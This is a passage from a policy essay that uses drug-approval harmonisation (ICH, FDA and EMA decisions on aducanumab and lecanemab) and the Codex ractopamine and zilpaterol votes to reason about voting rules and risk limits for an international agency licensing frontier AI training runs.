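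In October 2015 the members turned ICH into an association under Swiss law and opened it to regulators from elsewhere. China's regulator joined in 2017. By June 2026 ICH had 25 members and 43 observers, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* by Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator. A national regulator must apply at least three core guidelines before it can become a member, SBE News (2025) reports. These guidelines cover how long a drug stays stable in storage, how factories make its active ingredient, and how researchers conduct trials.

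A new guideline goes through five steps, which a textbook from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, sets out:

1. Experts from regulators and industry draft a technical document and negotiate until they agree on it.
2. The ICH assembly, including the industry members, confirms that there is enough scientific consensus to continue. The regulators then adopt the text as a draft guideline.
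3. Regulators publish the draft for comment in their own regions, and the experts revise it.
4. The regulators adopt the final version without a vote from industry.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into its own rules.

ICH guidelines now cover most of what a company does before it applies for approval. E6, the guideline on good clinical practice, sets rules for patients' consent, record-keeping and trial monitoring. Under E9, the 1998 guideline on statistics, companies should choose a trial's main outcome before they see the results. Swissmedic reported that ICH members adopted a common template for trial plans in November 2025. The Common Technical Document gives every application the same structure, with separate modules for summaries, manufacturing quality, animal and laboratory studies, and clinical trials. Only the first module, which holds items such as local forms and labels, differs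 by region.

ICH leaves the final judgement to each regulator. In 2016 the members agreed on headings under which a company should describe its drug's benefits and risks, but did not prescribe a method for weighing them. No member can take another to a tribunal for approving or refusing a drug, so ICH has avoided the problem that trade judges faced over beef.

### What a company has to prove

Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company. Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies, and the FDA must refuse a drug without it. Under the EU's 2004 regulation, a company cannot get an authorisation without sufficiently demonstrating its drug's quality, safety and efficacy.

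Neither law sets a numerical standard of proof, but statisticians customarily use one. Under E9, a trial normally counts as a success only if a drug that does nothing would have had at most a 2.5 percent chance of looking that much better than the comparison treatment. The FDA traditionally asked for two such trials. If the drug does nothing, the chance that both succeed is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600.

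The 2.5 percent is the chance that a useless drug succeeds in a trial, though people often read it as the chance that an approved drug doesn't work. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 10 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. Nine working drugs and about two of the 90 useless ones (90 × 0.025) succeed, so about a fifth of the successes are false. If each drug must succeed in two trials, about eight working drugs get through and the expected number of useless ones is 0.06, which brings the false share below 1 percent. Both results depend on how many of the 100 drugs work, which the trials don't measure.

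The test also doesn't measure whether the benefit is large enough to matter, because a big enough trial can detect an improvement too small for patients to notice. It is even less informative about rare harms. For drugs that patients take for a long time, ICH suggests that about 1,500 people should have received the drug before approval. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to AI tests that find no failures, a side effect that none of them suffered could still affect 1 person in 500. Regulators accept this uncertainty because they can monitor patients after approval and withdraw the drug. Withdrawal would not work for an AI model whose weights had been stolen.

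### How often American and European regulators agree

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates new drugs for the EU, and the European Commission makes the legally binding decision. Officials from the EMA and the FDA compared their decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. According to Paquet's summary, the two regulators reached the same initial decision in 91 percent of cases, and in 98 percent after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a second look. The final decisions differed on only two drugs, which the EMA approved and the FDA did not.

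The rise in agreement from 91 to 98 percent came mostly from better evidence. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that the FDA first declined eight drugs that the EMA had approved, and later approved all eight. Most of the FDA's second-round approvals came after companies sent it data that the EMA had already received during its own first review. According to the EMA, when the two agencies diverged, the most common reason was that they had reached different conclusions about efficacy.

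A study of drugs submitted to both the FDA and the EMA leaves out those submitted to only one. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) counted 347 new drugs that both regulators approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA approved. Most of these differences may have little to do with standards of proof. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) examined 814 FDA approvals for rare diseases and found that 271 had no counterpart in the EU by the end of 2023. The EMA had refused only 9 of the 271. For most of the others, companies had never applied, perhaps because they expected too little profit in Europe.

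Regulators agree much less often when they decide early. Each has a programme that gives extra help to drugs that early data suggest could be a major improvement. Companies asked both regulators for this status for 176 products, and *Considering Global Development* found that the regulators agreed on 63.6 percent of them, with both granting 55 requests and both denying 57. They split on the other 64. If each had granted requests at random at its actual rate, they would have agreed about half the time. Different evidence was seldom the cause, since companies had sent the two regulators different data in only seven of the 58 disagreements that the researchers checked against internal records. Some of the other disagreements came from differences in the programmes' rules.

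A licence to train an AI model is more like these early requests than a final drug approval, since reviewers would be forecasting from partial evidence what a product will do. The 98 percent figure is therefore the wrong one for negotiators to quote. The lower figure comes from two regulators that had co-operated closely for years and were reviewing the same data.

### Two Alzheimer's drugs

Aducanumab and lecanemab are antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The American and European regulators disagreed about both drugs, for different reasons.

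| | Aducanumab | Lecanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Two trials with conflicting results, 3,285 patients | One trial with a clear but small effect, 1,795 patients |
| FDA | Accelerated approval, 7 June 2021 | Accelerated approval, 6 January 2023; full approval, 6 July 2023 |
| EMA | Refusal, 16 December 2021 | Refusal, 25 July 2024; approval for a narrower group, 14 November 2024 |
| Main disagreement | How sure to be that the drug works | Whether a small benefit is worth the risk |

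Biogen stopped its two large trials of aducanumab early because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. In its later analysis of each trial, patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's outside advisers did not accept the successful trial as the main evidence for approval. Three FDA officials, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021), agreed with the advisers in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* that the trials were not enough to show a clinical benefit convincingly.

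The FDA approved the drug anyway by a different route. American law allows accelerated approval for a serious disease without good treatments if the drug changes a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The change must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Aducanumab had clearly reduced amyloid in every trial, and the officials thought this would probably slow the disease. The burden of proof stayed on Biogen, but the FDA lowered the standard of proof. Dunn and colleagues added that many patients and families had said they would accept uncertainty in exchange for earlier access, and that brain function lost during a delay would never return.

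In the EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021), European officials read the same results in almost the opposite way. They accepted that the drug reduced amyloid but said nobody had established a link between that and clinical improvement. They were also not satisfied that the drug was safe enough, because some patients' brain scans had shown signs of swelling or bleeding. Biogen asked for a re-examination, then withdrew the application on 20 April 2022, after the EMA's committee indicated that the data would not be enough.

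As a condition of accelerated approval, the FDA had required Biogen to run another trial to verify the benefit. In January 2024 Biogen (2024) announced that it was dropping the drug and ending that trial, which was supposed to settle the dispute. The company had found no partner or outside money for the drug, according to AJMC (2024), and was putting more effort into lecanemab, which it markets with the Japanese company Eisai. An AI agency that licensed a training run on the promise of later evidence might likewise never get it if the developer lost interest in the model. The agency would do better to demand the evidence before it licenses the next stage of training, while the developer still wants its approval.

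Lecanemab's trial gave a clearer result. After 18 months, patients' scores on an 18-point dementia scale had worsened by 1.21 points on the drug and 1.66 on placebo. The FDA called this difference of 0.45 points "clinically meaningful", and its advisers voted unanimously that the trial had verified a benefit. The drug can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and the danger is greatest for people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant. The FDA put a prominent warning on the label and advised testing for the variant before treatment, which left the choice to patients and their doctors.

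By July 2024 regulators in Japan, China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Israel had also approved lecanemab, as Alzheimer Europe noted when the EMA refused it. The EMA did not dispute the 0.45-point effect, but its committee considered it small and thought it did not outweigh the risk of serious side effects, including large bleeds that had put some patients in hospital. The two regulators accepted the same result but valued it differently, so no further trial could have resolved their disagreement.

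Eisai asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding people with two copies of ApoE4. It reanalysed the trial without the 274 patients in that group. Among the other 1,521, 8.9 percent of treated patients had brain swelling, compared with 12.6 percent of treated patients in the whole trial, and the benefit was 0.53 points. EMA (2024) recommended approval for this narrower group, on condition that patients have regular brain scans and that Eisai set up an EU-wide registry of side effects. The Commission authorised the drug in April 2025, after asking the committee whether newer safety information changed its opinion. People with two copies of the gene can still receive lecanemab in the United States but not in the EU.

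Eisai won approval without running a new trial by narrowing its application to a subgroup of patients. An applicant for an AI licence could do the same by accepting a lower cap on computation or an earlier pause for tests. Some caution is reasonable, because a company that searches old data for a favourable subgroup can usually find one. Here, doctors already knew that the gene raised the risk, so the committee had reason to trust the result.

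### Who writes the standards

Companies helped to found ICH and still help to write its guidelines, so critics complain that they shape the tests they later have to pass. Makers of generic drugs also have a seat on the management committee, according to Citeline's *IGBA Celebrates ICH Re-Election And CEO Committee Progress*. Only regulators adopt the final text, but the experts have to reach a consensus first, so company experts can resist a demanding requirement before any regulator votes on it. Leaving companies out would be difficult, because they run most of the trials and know which rules are practical. AI developers are fewer than drug companies and have an even larger share of the expertise in their field.

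The other complaint is that rich countries wrote the rules for everyone. Citeline's *Egyptian Agency Becomes First ICH Member From Africa, Get Rights To USP* records Egypt's entry in 2024, 34 years after the ICH was founded. Nigeria and South Africa followed in November 2025. By the time these countries joined, they had to apply core guidelines that others had written, some of them for hospitals with far more staff and equipment. Separate rules would also hurt poorer countries, since companies may not run extra trials for a small market. The complaint would be more serious for an AI treaty, because states with no frontier developers would share the danger from a training run without having had a say in the tests.

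### What an AI agency could copy

When ICH began, regulators in all three regions already relied on the same kind of experiment. British researchers had published a famous randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in 1948, and American law had required controlled studies since 1962. ICH's founders had to reconcile the details of a method they all trusted. AI evaluation has no such method, and the signatories of the Paris Declaration did not promise a common framework until November 2026. A drug trial also measures the outcome regulators care about, or can at least be checked against a trial that does. Models' scores on tests for catastrophic abilities cannot be checked this way.

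Those scores are surrogate endpoints, as amyloid was for aducanumab. Two states could accept the same score on a virology test and still disagree about whether it predicts that a novice could build a weapon. If an AI council adopted today's tests as a common standard, it might give them more authority than is justified. The council could start with the parts of the ICH system that don't depend on a mature science, such as a single application format, so that reviewers in different countries would at least be judging the same file.

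Separate decisions are harder to copy for frontier AI, because a refusal in Brussels would not protect Europeans from a training run in Texas. Suppose two regulators decided on 176 training runs as they did on the 176 early requests for drugs. Then 119 runs would go ahead if one approval were enough, but only 55 if both regulators had to approve. States that kept separate decisions would have to choose between these two rules, and the choice would matter more than any shared guideline.

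Separate decisions about medicines also let regulators learn from one another at limited risk. Americans had been taking lecanemab for two years when the Commission asked about new safety information, so any harm they suffered could inform Europe's decision. But if one state licenses a dangerous training run, the others may discover the danger at the same time as the state that approved it.

The approach used for medicines suits the release of a finished AI model better than its training, since a government can often keep a chatbot off its own market as it can a drug. A treaty could therefore require a joint decision before training and leave release to each member, except for models whose weights anyone can download.

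## A disputed food-safety standard adopted by two votes

A joint decision on training runs would need a rule for what happens when members can't agree. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body that writes international food standards, tries to reach consensus and votes only if that fails. In July 2012 it voted 69 to 67 to limit residues of the growth drug ractopamine in meat. Several of the largest governments that had opposed the limits kept their bans on the drug.

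### How Codex writes a standard

The UN's food agency, the FAO, and the World Health Organization (WHO) created Codex in 1963 to protect consumers and ensure fair practices in the food trade. Any state that belongs to either organisation may join. In 2012 it had 184 member states, plus the EU (WHO, *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*, 2012). Industry associations and consumer groups can attend but not vote. Governments don't have to adopt a Codex standard, but one that does can more easily defend its food rules if another country challenges them at the WTO.

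The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, a group of independent scientists, assesses residues of veterinary drugs. The scientists work mostly from unpublished studies that belong to the drug's maker, according to FAO (2010). They divide the largest dose that has no effect by a safety factor to get an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. The committee then proposes a maximum residue limit for each kind of tissue, low enough to keep a normal diet below that intake. It assumes that farmers use the drug as directed and leaves misuse to national inspectors. In the dispute over hormone-treated beef, however, trade judges let Europe count the risk of misuse.

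A proposed standard goes through eight steps. Members approve the work, the secretariat arranges a draft, governments comment and a specialist committee revises the text. The full Commission adopts the text as a draft at Step 5. Governments comment again at Step 6, the committee revises again at Step 7, and the Commission adopts the final standard at Step 8.

Under the rules of procedure, members must make every effort to reach consensus before they vote on a standard. The chairperson judges whether they have done so, though the Commission can overrule her. A simple majority of the votes cast is then enough to adopt the standard. The EU votes on behalf of its member states and casts one vote for each that is present.

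### The safe dose and the six volunteers

Ractopamine is a beta-agonist, a drug that acts on some of the same receptors as adrenaline, and a large enough dose makes a person's heart race. Farmers mix it into the feed of pigs and cattle before slaughter so the animals put on more lean meat for less feed. The United States approved it for pigs in 1999, and about 25 countries allowed it by 2011.

The expert committee set the acceptable daily intake in 2004, based mainly on one human study. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, describes the study in detail in *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009). Six healthy men aged 19 to 26 took a placebo and five doses of between 5 and 40 milligrams, at least 48 hours apart. Their heart rates rose by about 20 beats a minute at 15 milligrams and about 50 at 40 milligrams. The researchers withdrew one man before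 the highest dose because he could feel his heart pounding. They saw no apparent response at 5 milligrams.

The committee treated 5 milligrams, or 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight for a 75-kilogram man, as the dose with no effect. It divided the 67 micrograms by 50, using a factor of 10 for differences between people and another factor of 5 for sensitive people and the small size of the study. It rounded the result, 1.34, down to 1 microgram per kilogram a day, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram person.

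The committee used this to propose limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 of liver and 90 of kidney. Someone eating meat exactly at these limits would need 6 kilograms of muscle, 1.5 kilograms of liver or two-thirds of a kilogram of kidney every day to reach 60 micrograms. They would have to eat 500 kilograms of muscle at one sitting to reach the lowest dose in the study.

EFSA reviewed this reasoning for the European Commission and concluded that the study could not support a safe intake. The researchers had designed it as a preliminary trial to choose doses for a larger one, and it was not blinded. With six people, it had less than a 20 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in the amount of blood the heart pumps. It would have needed about 60 people to reach the usual 80 percent. The volunteers included no children and nobody with heart disease, which affects 10 to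 15 percent of the population. When EFSA fitted a curve to the results, it could not rule out an effect at any dose above zero.

EFSA agreed with the expert committee that ractopamine was unlikely to cause cancer. But it refused to use a larger safety factor to account for doubts about the drug's effects on the heart, because it considered the choice of factor more or less arbitrary. The committee's secretariat replied that studies in monkeys supported the acceptable daily intake. It also told members that EFSA had worked from the published evaluation rather than the raw data. According to EFSA's opinion, however, the manufacturer had supplied the original study reports, and the opinion includes a new analysis of each volunteer's results.

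The 500-kilogram figure is good evidence that any risk from residues is small for most people. EFSA's criticisms are also sound, because a trial of six young men is poor evidence about children or heart patients. The two bodies read the same results but disagreed about how good the evidence must be before anyone sets a limit.

### Four years at the last step

The EU first objected on legal grounds. In 2007 it told the specialist committee that it could not support the limits because a 1996 directive banned beta-agonists for growth. The committee noted that this was not a scientific argument and sent the limits on for final adoption in 2008. EFSA published its criticisms in 2009. The American Institute in Taiwan, which represents the United States in Taipei, accused the EU in *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012) of looking for a scientific rationale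 for a position it already held. The dates support that accusation, but the volunteer study already had its weaknesses before anyone had a motive to look for them.

China objected for a different reason. Many Chinese people eat pigs' lungs, stomachs and intestines, for which the expert committee had proposed no limits. Chinese laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing fed ractopamine to pigs and measured the residue in each organ. In Wuhan they found more in the lungs than in the liver or kidneys, and could still detect it in the lungs nine days after the last dose.

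The expert committee reviewed these studies in 2010 and kept its limits. It calculated that a normal diet would supply about half of the acceptable daily intake, and reasoned that people usually eat lung in place of other meat. China said it could consider the limits once the experts had finished assessing lung and other offal. Further research could therefore have persuaded China, but the EU also opposed any drug given only for growth, even if its residues were harmless.

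Members failed to reach consensus in 2010. The chairperson then set up an informal group of eleven members, including the United States, China and the EU, but the group also failed. The EU complained of irregularities in how the group had worked.

In July 2011 the United States asked for a vote. The official report, reproduced by the University of Reading (2011), describes three camps. One wanted to vote and adopt the limits, another wanted to drop them, and the third would have accepted them but thought a vote would damage the credibility of Codex. Members therefore voted first on whether to decide on adoption that year. They chose a secret ballot by 64 to 54, with 6 abstentions, and then rejected a decision that year by 68 to 59, with 9 abstentions, according to *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci 2012). American officials blamed "non-science questions"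 for the delay (USTR 2011).

### The vote of July 2012

A year later Ghana asked for a vote on adoption and the EU asked for a secret ballot. The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members chose a secret ballot by 92 to 41, decided to proceed by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions. If one government had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been a tie and the limits would have failed.

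New evidence did not produce the majority. The American delegates reported that countries had exchanged views beforehand without substantively changing their positions. Because the ballot was secret, outsiders can't tell which governments had changed their votes since 2011, or why.

Supporters said the experts had reviewed ractopamine three times and called the limits safe each time. They added that no government would have to let its own farmers use the drug, and that poorer countries that could not assess drugs themselves needed a standard to check imports against. They also argued that if objections unrelated to safety could block this limit, such objections could block any other. The United States had campaigned for limits several times stricter than its own, which at the time were 50 micrograms per kilogram in pork and 30 in beef, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine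 Limits for Beef and Pork*.

Opponents did not accept that the science was settled, and the EU relied on EFSA's finding that the data were insufficient. They also objected to how the decision was made. China had argued in 2011 that a standard would lack credibility without its support and the EU's, because together they produced about 70 percent of the world's pork. After the vote, the European Commission argued in its *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) that a standard must be universally accepted to be universally applicable. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, complained that "trade concerns are trumping science".

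Both sides could appeal to principles that Codex had adopted in 1995. These require standards to rest on sound science but also let members consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to health and fair trade. The two sides never agreed whether public dislike of growth drugs is such a factor. Another principle lets a government decline to accept a standard, without preventing its adoption, if it agrees on the necessary level of health protection but differs on other matters. The EU had tried to delete that principle in 1995. The principle did not fit the ractopamine dispute well, because the EU denied that the limits gave enough protection.

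### What the losing governments did next

The EU announced at once that it would keep its ban, which still covered imports. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports that EU farm ministers deplored the adoption of the limits that October. Russia stopped importing American beef, pork and turkey because of ractopamine in February 2013, seven months after the vote.

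China also kept its ban, and the size of its market eventually led American farmers to change their practices. In October 2019 the meat companies JBS and Tyson, wanting to sell more pork to China, told their American suppliers to stop giving pigs ractopamine. In the trade deal it signed with the United States in January 2020, China promised only to assess the drug's risks in consultation with American experts.

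Taiwan moved the other way, although it belongs to neither the FAO nor the WHO and so had no vote. The United States had been pressing its government to accept beef containing ractopamine, which the opposition resisted. Newsroom Formosa (2012) reported that after the Codex decision an official hoped opponents would use the standard as a reference. In August 2012 the government announced that it would allow residues in imported beef. It extended this to pork in January 2021, and voters rejected a proposal to restore the ban in a referendum that December. A standard from a neutral body may have helped a government that already wanted to change its rules, but it did not persuade governments that didn't want to.

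Food Safety News expected the limits to make it easier for the United States to challenge import bans at the WTO. Alemanno and Capodieci predicted another endless transatlantic dispute, but doubted that judges could give a narrowly adopted standard the same weight as one adopted by consensus. No government brought the question to a WTO panel in the ten years after the vote.

### Growth hormones in 1995 and zilpaterol in 2023

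Codex members have also split over other drugs that make animals grow faster or give more milk.

| Year | Drug | Question | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Five growth hormones for cattle | Adopt the limits | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53 percent |
| 1995 | Bovine somatotropin, which raises milk yields | Postpone the decision | 33 | 31 | 6 | 52 percent |
| 2012 | Ractopamine | Adopt the limits | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51 percent |
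| 2023 | Zilpaterol, a beta-agonist for cattle | Adopt the limits | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64 percent |

The five hormones were among the six in the EC-Hormones dispute, which the United States took to the WTO in 1996. The United States had asked for a secret ballot in 1995. The Codex Alimentarius Commission recorded that the European Community's observer called this regrettable because members had just decided to be more transparent. That October, a British minister told parliament that the hormone limits were not binding and that the European ban remained, according to Hansard (1995). In 2012 the EU asked for a secret ballot.

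In 1995, members first voted by roll call on whether to postpone the hormone decision, so some of their positions are public. China, Egypt and Iran voted with the United States against delay. In 2012 the EU counted all three among the opponents of ractopamine. Here too, governments had taken positions drug by drug, so a country's vote on hormones did not reliably predict its position on ractopamine.

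When members keep waiting for consensus, a standard can stall, as the limits for bovine somatotropin did. Members postponed the limits in 1995 and still had not adopted them twenty years later, after the expert committee had assessed the drug for a third time (DairyReporter, *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard*, 2015).

The EU and others opposed zilpaterol before the expert committee had assessed it. In 2012 they argued that an assessment would waste the committee's time, since the EU would block consensus whatever the experts found. The United States replied that nobody should judge a substance before its risk assessment. On advice from the FAO's lawyers, the Commission sent zilpaterol to the experts.

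According to Leprêtre (2022), a food regulation specialist at a law firm, members accepted the limits as a draft by a large majority in November 2022, but a proposal to go straight to the final step fell three votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Leprêtre (2024) reports that when members took up the limits again on 28 November 2023, they agreed almost unanimously that the expert assessment was sound, though Thailand and some others wanted limits for more tissues. They still voted only 86 to 51 to advance the limits to the last step, and 88 to 49 to adopt them. Most of the 49 were therefore objecting to something other than the science.

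Britain, with China's support, had proposed a last-minute compromise footnote stating that countries should trade meat from treated cattle only by mutual agreement. Opponents said the footnote would create second-class standards and that governments could refuse the meat anyway. The EU said afterwards that it would keep refusing it. China called the result disappointing and the second "failure of Codex" it had witnessed (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023).

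Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, blames the dispute on Codex's link with the WTO. He argues that senior food officials used to settle matters among themselves, but since 1995 governments have fought over standards because they can be used in trade disputes. He fears that more majority voting will undermine the legitimacy of Codex. Most standards still pass without a vote, including hundreds at the 2023 session, so the damage seems confined to a few drugs.

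### What the votes mean for an AI agency

Suppose an AI agency adopted a limit on the risk of training runs by 69 votes to 67. If the 67 thought the limit too loose, they would be worse off than the EU was in 2012, because they could not stop the danger at the border as the EU stopped the meat. If they thought it too strict, its effect would depend on which states they were. China and the EU could ignore the ractopamine vote because they produced most of the world's pork. If the United States and China were both among the 67 and ignored the limit, it would bind few of the runs that matter. The majority would then need something the losing states want, such as chips or customers, since JBS and Tyson gave up ractopamine for access to the Chinese market.

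An agency could also follow the Codex chairperson's procedure for zilpaterol, in which members discussed the expert assessment first and then what to do about it. Reviewers might estimate that a run has between a 1 in 50,000 and a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe. Members would first say whether they accept the estimate, and then whether that risk is low enough. A state with a limit of 1 in 100,000 could accept the estimate and still vote against the run.

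States will answer the first question honestly only if they lose nothing by it. In trade law, a government that exceeds an international standard needs a scientific justification, so the EU had good reason to look for one after its legal objection failed. An AI treaty that punished members for admitting a low tolerance for risk would encourage them to dispute the science instead, and reviewers would waste time on objections that no evidence could answer. Members could reduce this problem by stating their limits before the assessment begins and saying which findings would change their vote, as China did with its request about lungs.

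When states object that the evidence is too weak, somebody has to be responsible for getting more. EFSA had worked out that a reliable study needed about 60 volunteers, but Codex could only call for data and could not make the manufacturer run the trial. An agency that licenses AI training could make the applicant run the test that dissenting experts specify before it votes. The treaty would have to limit the number of these tests, or a minority that opposed the training run on principle could keep demanding more.

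Delay would also be a bigger problem for AI than for food. Eight years passed between the setting of a safe intake for ractopamine and the vote, and in the meantime each country applied its own rule. An AI standard delayed for that long would cover models no longer in use. Members would therefore have to settle in advance whether developers may train while the agency is deadlocked. States that want licensing would push to bar training until the agency decides, and states that host the developers would push for national rules to apply until then.

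## How a common standard can end up as weak as its most lenient member's

Codex adopted its ractopamine limits by a simple majority. The members of an AI agency might instead insist on unanimity, a larger majority or a separate vote on every run. Even if the members' opinions stay the same, these rules can produce limits that differ by a factor of 10,000.

### Five states and one limit

In a hypothetical example, five states negotiate a limit on the chance that a training run causes a catastrophe. State A would accept at most 1 in a million, B 1 in 100,000, C 1 in 10,000, D 1 in 1,000 and E 1 in 100. There is no limit yet, and any state may block a stricter one.

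All five states can agree on a limit of 1 in 100, because the other four think a loose limit is better than none. When D proposes 1 in 1,000, E blocks it. The common limit is therefore the one E would have chosen alone.

A simple majority sets the limit at C's 1 in 10,000, because A, B and C outvote anyone who wants a looser limit, and C, D and E outvote anyone who wants a stricter one. If every member must approve each licence, the strictest state, A, sets the limit by refusing any run above 1 in a million.

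| What members vote on | Votes needed | Highest risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter common limit | 5 of 5 | 1 in 100 |
| A stricter common limit | 4 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A common limit, or each licence | 3 of 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each licence | 4 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Each licence | 5 of 5 | 1 in a million |

A unanimity rule can produce either the loosest or the strictest result, depending on what happens when members disagree. The most lenient state gets its way if training continues until all members agree to restrict it, and the strictest does if training waits until all members agree to allow it. Requiring four votes in five has the same effect in a milder form, so a large majority is a cautious requirement only when members are voting on whether to permit something.

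Most treaty bodies prefer to decide by consensus. Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames this practice for delays and deadlock, including the failure of the WTO's Doha round of trade talks, but adds that many governments want large forums so that a few powerful states do not decide for them.

### When a dissatisfied state can leave

A state that loses a vote over a treaty can refuse to sign, as Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, whereas a district that loses a vote in a national parliament must still obey the law.

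Suppose the five states host 20 frontier runs a year, each run carries the maximum risk it is allowed, and a majority has set that maximum at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 0.2 percent. E then threatens to leave and return to its old limit of 1 in 100.

If E has no frontier developers, its departure adds no risk for now, and the others can keep their limit. If E hosts 10 of the 20 runs, its departure raises the yearly risk to about 9.7 percent. If E would stay under a common limit of 1 in 1,000, the other four would be safer adopting it, because it would keep the total near 2 percent.

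Let *n* be the number of runs, *k* the number that the leaver hosts, *m* the majority's limit, *e* the leaver's own limit and *c* a compromise that would keep it in. For small risks, the compromise is safer when

*k* > *n*(*c* − *m*) / (*e* − *m*).

Here the right-hand side is about 1.8, so a state with only two of the 20 runs could get the limit loosened tenfold by threatening to leave, without winning a vote. That threat gives a host state something close to a veto under any voting rule, and the United States and China host the leading developers.

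A strict state has much less leverage. If A and B left in protest, C, D and E would loosen the limit to 1 in 1,000, and A and B would still face the risk. The exception is a state that supplies something developers need. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips.

### Whether broad treaties have to be shallow

Political scientists call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. By that definition, a limit of 1 in 100 has no depth for E. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states mostly obey treaties because most treaties require only modest changes.

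In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, either can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate for two periods. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of co-operating. A deeper treaty therefore needs harsher punishment, which some states won't accept.

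Downs, Rocke and Barsoom give the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution as an example of a broad and shallow agreement. Its members reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping. Their later paper, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), explains why states might admit members one after another according to their preferences. Gilligan illustrates the reasoning with eleven states lined up from the keenest to the least keen. If all eleven vote on one policy, they choose what the sixth state wants, but if the five keenest start alone, they choose what the third wants.

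Gilligan replied that admitting more states weakens a treaty only when every member must adopt the same policy. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2. If all five join on different terms, the fifth cuts only to 1.34 units, the state that proposes the treaty cuts to 0.51, and the other three cut to 0.11 each. The total falls from 6 units to about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth out, the total is about 3.5, because the fifth still emits 2 and the others gain less from cutting.

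The result depends on the assumption that no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts it, which Gilligan acknowledges as a limitation. Without that condition, the fifth state would rather stay out and benefit from the others' cuts. Tailored terms also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes a choice between offering every state the same incentives, which is wasteful because some need less, and taking on the extra work of negotiating many separate bargains.

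The reply that states can join on different terms is weaker for frontier AI than for pollution. Suppose E joins with a limit of 1 in 200 while everyone else keeps to 1 in 10,000. If E hosts half the runs, the yearly risk falls from 9.7 to about 5 percent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from E, so the strict states can't offset it by tightening their own limits. Developers could also move their runs to E, a possibility that Gilligan's model leaves out. Different terms would work better if the treaty stopped them from moving.

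The evidence from treaties is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* found that the GATT and its successor, the WTO, increased trade between members most when membership was smallest. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues studied more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* Fewer states ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement clauses made no significant difference to ratification, and more states ratified treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes.

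If AI followed that pattern, the agency would lose more members by setting a numerical risk limit than by requiring inspections. But Bernauer and colleagues concede that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty, in which case their sample leaves out the problems most like frontier AI. Inspecting a data centre full of trade secrets is also more intrusive than checking most environmental reports.

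The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, attracted members by letting them choose their commitments. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* explains that a state can apply the convention directly to private companies or take other measures. This suited the United States, but a licensing treaty with the same clause could leave out the companies that train the models.

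### How existing treaties hold a minimum

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, whose council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that does not comply with a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO calls this "conditional binding force", because a standard binds only the states that have not notified a difference from it. The council can therefore set a fairly demanding standard without driving out the states that fall short of it.

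Other states' power to refuse access keeps the minimum standard from weakening. They have to recognise a foreign certificate only if the issuing state applies requirements at least as strict as ICAO's, so a lax state's airlines can lose their routes. ICAO also audits how well states oversee safety. If auditors can't get enough evidence that a state meets a requirement, they record a finding against it, which puts the burden of proof on the state. Anyone can compare states' scores in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*.

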